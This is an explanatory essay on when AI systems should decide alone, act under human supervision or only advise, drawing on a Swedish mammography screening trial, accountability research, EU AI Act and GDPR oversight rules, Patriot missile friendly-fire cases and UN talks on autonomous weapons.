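The best-tested division of work between an AI and physicians comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening. In standard practice, two radiologists read every examination. In the trial's AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

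The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the detection rates and workload, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

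| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

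Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, while the number of false alarms hardly changed. Under the joint-accuracy formula, this division of work could succeed because a second reading helps most where the first is most likely to be wrong, and the AI directed second readings to the women at highest risk. Those examinations also contain more cancers, which may help radiologists, since people are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare.

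The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. The researchers chose it because finding more cancers at screening could simply mean finding more harmless ones. They decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if its interval cancer rate was less than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening passed because even the upper end of that interval was below 20%, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

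The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the extra cancers would ever have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer at screening raises the measured sensitivity without helping the patient. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also changed two things at once, by redirecting the second readings and by showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Radiologists working with the AI did at least as well as pairs of radiologists working without it, but the trial did not test whether the AI alone would have done as well. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, the trial provides no direct evidence on whether the AI could safely clear the lowest-risk women without a radiologist.

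## Who should decide: stakes, time, responsibility and law

If a future trial showed that software reading mammograms alone makes fewer mistakes than a radiologist working with it, the joint-accuracy condition would favour removing the radiologist. But people also give reasons for human control that don't depend on accuracy. Someone should answer for the decision, and the person affected should be able to contest it. Some choices depend on values, some harm is irreversible, and a fault in one widely used system can harm many people at once. These reasons support some form of human control, but often don't require a human to approve every decision.

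### Someone to answer for the decision

Nobody can dismiss, fine or imprison software, so *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) treats accountability as an argument for human oversight separate from the correction of errors. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (Gillespie, 2022) requires systems to be designed so that, after an accident, an enquiry can trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system.

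An enquiry may blame someone who had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers, while the nearest human operator takes the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The accident began with a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not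 to shut down the reactor to fix it.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to blaming only them. Similarly, the operator in the Uber crash in Tempe could have watched the road, but Uber had made inattention more likely. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

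Responsibility can also rest with whoever controls the system as a whole. Gillespie reports that the English and Scottish Law Commissions want the organisations that supply and maintain an automated driving system to be responsible when a vehicle is autonomous, and the driver to be responsible otherwise. The need for someone to be accountable is therefore a good reason to put a person or company in charge of an AI system, but it justifies having a person approve each decision only if that person has the time, information and authority to change it.

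### A decision that people can contest

Someone who is refused a benefit may know something the agency does not, such as that its records count the same wages twice. To contest the refusal, they need to learn the reason, present their evidence and reach someone who can change the result. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on relationships among professionals, developers and the people affected, as well as on how a reviewer deals with the machine. An appeal gives the affected person a part in that oversight.

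But software could still make the first decision, because an appeal comes after it. Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply for a benefit. Software would wrongly refuse 200 of them, and caseworkers would wrongly refuse 500. If half of those people appeal and a human panel corrects 80% of the cases it hears, 120 people remain wrongly refused with the software and 300 with the caseworkers. Of the 120, 100 never appealed, so the agency should also audit a sample of refusals.

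A second program might decide appeals faster and more accurately than a panel. This is a serious objection to using a panel when the dispute is over facts, such as the double-counted wages. It is weaker when the applicant complains that the rule itself is unfair, because the program has no authority to change the rule and the applicant needs access to someone who does.

### Choices that rest on values

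Accuracy only makes sense for questions that have a right answer. A stethoscope's software can estimate the chance of valve disease, but medical facts alone cannot determine how many unnecessary scans are worth accepting to avoid missing one case. A hospital answers that question when it sets the software's alarm threshold, even if no one there discusses it.

People can make value judgements in advance and leave a machine to apply them, which may be fairer than letting physicians each use their own threshold. This approach works well for policies that apply to everyone, but less well when the values belong to the person affected. In Gillespie's example, a care robot offers medication to an elderly person, who has a legal right to refuse. The robot may offer it again after five minutes, but a human with medical judgement should step in after several refusals. The robot is not entitled to force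 the drug on anyone, even if it can predict perfectly that the drug would help.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Pausing before acting is often worthwhile when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose an AI recommends an operation and is wrong 5% of the time, and a needless operation does 100 units of harm. A second examination would take a week and catch 80% of the AI's errors, so it would prevent 4 units of harm on average. The patient should wait if the delay does 2 units of harm, but not if the disease is spreading quickly and the delay does 10.

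Waiting can do irreversible harm too, so the risk of irreversible harm is not always a reason to delay. It is not always a reason for a human to decide either, since the second examination could be a laboratory test. If a person only looks at the machine's output and approves it, the patient suffers the effects of the delay and gets little protection.

### One error repeated everywhere

A faulty software update can harm patients at every hospital that installs it, while a careless physician harms only their own patients. Suppose 100 hospitals each examine 10,000 patients a month. Physicians would make mistakes with 2% of these patients, or 20,000 a month, and software with 1%, or 10,000. If a bad update raised the software's error rate to 10% for a month before anyone noticed, it would cause 90,000 extra mistakes.

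The software could still be better on average. If such an update came once every 20 months, the software would average 14,500 mistakes a month, compared with the physicians' 20,000. If one came every nine months, the two would make the same number of mistakes. A more accurate system can therefore be worth using despite the risk of a shared fault, but that risk is a strong reason to limit how far a fault can spread. If five hospitals tried each update for a month before the others installed it, a bad one would cause 4,500 extra mistakes instead of 90,000.

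Having a person at every hospital approve the software's answers might help less than this, because physicians who have learned to rely on the software may all accept the same wrong answer.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that a single fault can affect many people even without advanced AI. The scheme automatically spread people's annual income evenly over the year, which gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Individuals could dispute their debts, but ending the scheme required someone to question the calculation itself.

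### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

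- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The article is unusual in writing a psychological finding into law, but it requires only that people be enabled "to remain aware" of the bias. The experiments on warnings suggest that awareness alone offers little protection. The duty to let people interpret and override the output may matter more, depending on how the provider designs the system and how much time the employer allows. The requirement for a safe state can be met only if the system has one. A scanner can stop safely, but people may die if a missile battery stops during an attack.

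The Act has a separate rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. According to the Act's recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this is because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person.

Suppose each reviewer confirms 95% of true matches and 30% of false ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm about 90% of true matches and only 9% of false ones. Requiring both to confirm a match therefore protects innocent people but misses some true matches. However, two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake, and each may leave the careful work to the other. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this kind in a hiring process with two official overseers,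 because neither was clearly responsible.

The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

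Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

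A bank cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign each loan refusal, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators have said that token human involvement does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

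### Whether oversight rules make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. Second, because the policies promise a safeguard that doesn't work, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, and they shift responsibility from agencies and suppliers to front-line staff.

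The EU AI Act could encourage companies to shift blame to the employees who oversee AI systems. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions. That gives a company a reason to write careful instructions and then blame the employee who departed from them. The Act also requires companies to give overseers competence, training and authority. According to the online guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, overseers most often lack authority. They do not really have it if a manager reviews each override as an exception.

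One reply to Green is that regulators can make oversight rules testable. An agency could plant errors in a sample of cases and require its reviewers to catch at least 60% of them while keeping 98% of correct outputs. If the AI is right 95% of the time, reviewers who just meet this standard would raise accuracy to 96.1%. If reviewers failed, the agency could not count them as a safeguard and would have to improve the review, restrict the system or stop using it.

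Regulators have not gone this far. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how companies should provide the required human or how anyone will enforce the rule. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, makes a start by going through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. But Gaube and colleagues warn that compliance criteria are hard to turn into measurements, and that standard tests may miss how people, software and organisations interact.

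A good test would answer Green's first criticism but only part of the second. Suppose an agency uses software to predict which claimants will commit fraud, partly from where they live. Reviewers might correct many wrong predictions, but the public might still object to treating people as suspects because of their neighbourhood. Green's remedy addresses both criticisms by requiring an agency first to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case before it could go ahead.

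### Weapons: little time and irreversible harm

In missile defence, a wrong shot kills people, which favours careful human judgement, but a missile may arrive before anyone has time for it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both people aboard, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A British military inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that the classification would probably have changed if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing.

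On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

The crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop and those who shot down the F/A-18 were on it, but human oversight did not prevent either loss. The first crew had a minute to judge a classification, with little independent evidence. In the F/A-18 case, the officer seems not to have realised that readying the launchers would amount to deciding to fire.

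Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The US Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets. A crew might have trusted the system because it was almost always right, yet nearly a third of the targets it identified could have been friendly aircraft.

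Gillespie proposes a way to decide which actions need human judgement. Designers divide the system into parts and give each one an "authorised power", the set of actions it may take without approval from the part above it. Before acting, each part predicts the consequences of its options and checks that its preferred option is within its power. If no option is allowed, it takes a safe action and refers the problem to the part above it, and if necessary to the person in charge. Designers can also require the system always to ask before taking certain critical actions. Learning software may suggest options, but Gillespie would keep it out of the component that authorises them.

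Technical limits are fairly easy to set for low-level tasks, such as how far a launcher may turn. They are harder to set when the question is whether an action is reasonable. Gillespie points out that "reasonable" is a legal and social term, not an engineering one. The system must also avoid referring many cases needlessly to the person in charge, who would otherwise stop trusting it and have no time to think.

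Under this scheme, a Patriot battery might track and aim at objects automatically, fire at ballistic missiles during a declared attack, and refer anything that could be an aircraft to a person. But this would not have saved the F/A-18, because the system had misidentified it as a missile. Limits on what a machine may shoot at depend on how well it recognises targets, and Gillespie lists reliable identification among the main problems. Restricting automatic fire to certain areas and hours, and keeping friendly aircraft out, is more robust because it does not depend on recognition.

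### What governments have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than ten years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records that an expert group had reached consensus on elements for a possible agreement, including measures on responsibility and a requirement for control and human judgement. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

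The agreed wording allows very different practices. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the wording does not require constant, direct human control over a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Such a ban would be easier to check than a general duty of control because it concerns what a weapon is for. However, it would not have covered a Patriot system firing at something it had wrongly classified as a missile.

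Governments also disagree about accountability. In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's statement that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that some participants think new rules are needed because the law of war places duties on states and individuals, not machines. Agreeing that a human must answer for an attack does not settle whether that person is the commander, the operator or the designer.

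The talks ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules within two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. All 128 member states must agree to any result, so a single government can block it.

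Presidents Biden and Xi made a clearer statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024, though it is not a treaty. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The case for human control is unusually strong here because the harm would be immense and permanent, and a country whose submarines can survive an attack does not have to answer a warning within minutes.

However, the statement does not define control. A president who formally decides but relies on an AI's warning of an attack could make the same mistake as the Patriot crew. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Keeping a human in control of nuclear weapons is most useful if the human has evidence from a separate source and permission to disbelieve the machine.

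### Four arrangements compared

An organisation can let an AI decide alone and then audit its decisions, let it act while a human can stop it, let it advise a human who decides, or not use it. The conditions below are a rough guide to when each arrangement is suitable.

| | AI alone, with audit | AI acts, human can stop it | AI advises, human decides | Human without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes of one decision | Low | Low to moderate | High | High |
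| Reversibility | Easy to undo | Easy to undo if caught early | Hard to undo | Hard to undo |
| Time available | Any, even fractions of a second | Enough to notice and intervene | Enough to examine the evidence | Enough to do the whole task |
| Ease of checking | Errors show up in later samples | Errors show up as they happen | The person has independent evidence | Nobody can check the AI's answer well |
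| AI errors | Rare, and audits confirm it | Occasional | Common enough for review to help | Frequent, or nobody knows |

Real decisions rarely fit a single category. When the stakes are high but the AI's errors are very rare, a human reviewer may do more harm than good, and the reviewer's time may be better spent on audits. When the stakes are high and there is no time for review, a person has to set limits in advance on what the AI may do. Organisations should measure the AI's error rate on their own cases, because the developer's test results may not apply to them.

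### A benefits refusal, a code change, a scan and a missile

A benefits agency could let software approve clear cases alone, with audits, but a caseworker should decide refusals, because an overpayment usually does less harm than leaving someone without money for food. Suppose the software proposes to refuse 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and 100 of those refusals are wrong. If caseworkers correct 60 of them but wrongly approve 45 of the 900 claims that should be refused, their review is worthwhile, before counting their time, as long as a wrong refusal does at least three-quarters as much harm as a wrong payment. Most people would probably say it does far more, but a legislature should make that judgement about poverty and public money openly. The applicant also needs a reason for the refusal and a way to appeal.

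A small code change with good tests can go ahead while a programmer watches, or with only a later audit, because the company can undo it. A change that deletes customer records or alters payments should wait for a person to approve it. The evidence on code review suggests that this person needs time and a specific test to run, since a quick look often misses defects that cause no visible error. Someone must judge beforehand which changes are irreversible. This is difficult because undoing a code change does not recover data that the change has already leaked.

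For a screening scan, the best-tested arrangement is that of the Swedish trial, where the AI advised and radiologists decided. Letting software clear the lowest-risk women without a radiologist might work, but it would need its own trial, with an audit that follows those women for years, because a missed cancer may take that long to show up. Even with better software, health authorities would still have to judge how many healthy women a programme may call back, and how many harmless cancers it may treat, to find one dangerous cancer early. Each woman can still decide whether to attend.

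In missile defence, a person may have time to stop a shot but not to investigate the target. The most important human decision then comes before the attack, when a commander chooses whether to switch on automatic fire, where and for how long. The commander and their government should answer for that choice. The operator should answer only for what he or she could have changed in the time available.

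Suppose an object is either a missile that will kill 20 soldiers or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, and every shot hits. Firing minimises expected deaths whenever the chance that the object is a missile exceeds 1 in 11. A battery following that rule would fire at an object even if it were nine times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. Some commanders might accept this, while others would refuse to kill their own side on such odds. More accurate software would make the dilemma rarer, but someone would still have to choose how likely a missile must be before the battery fires.
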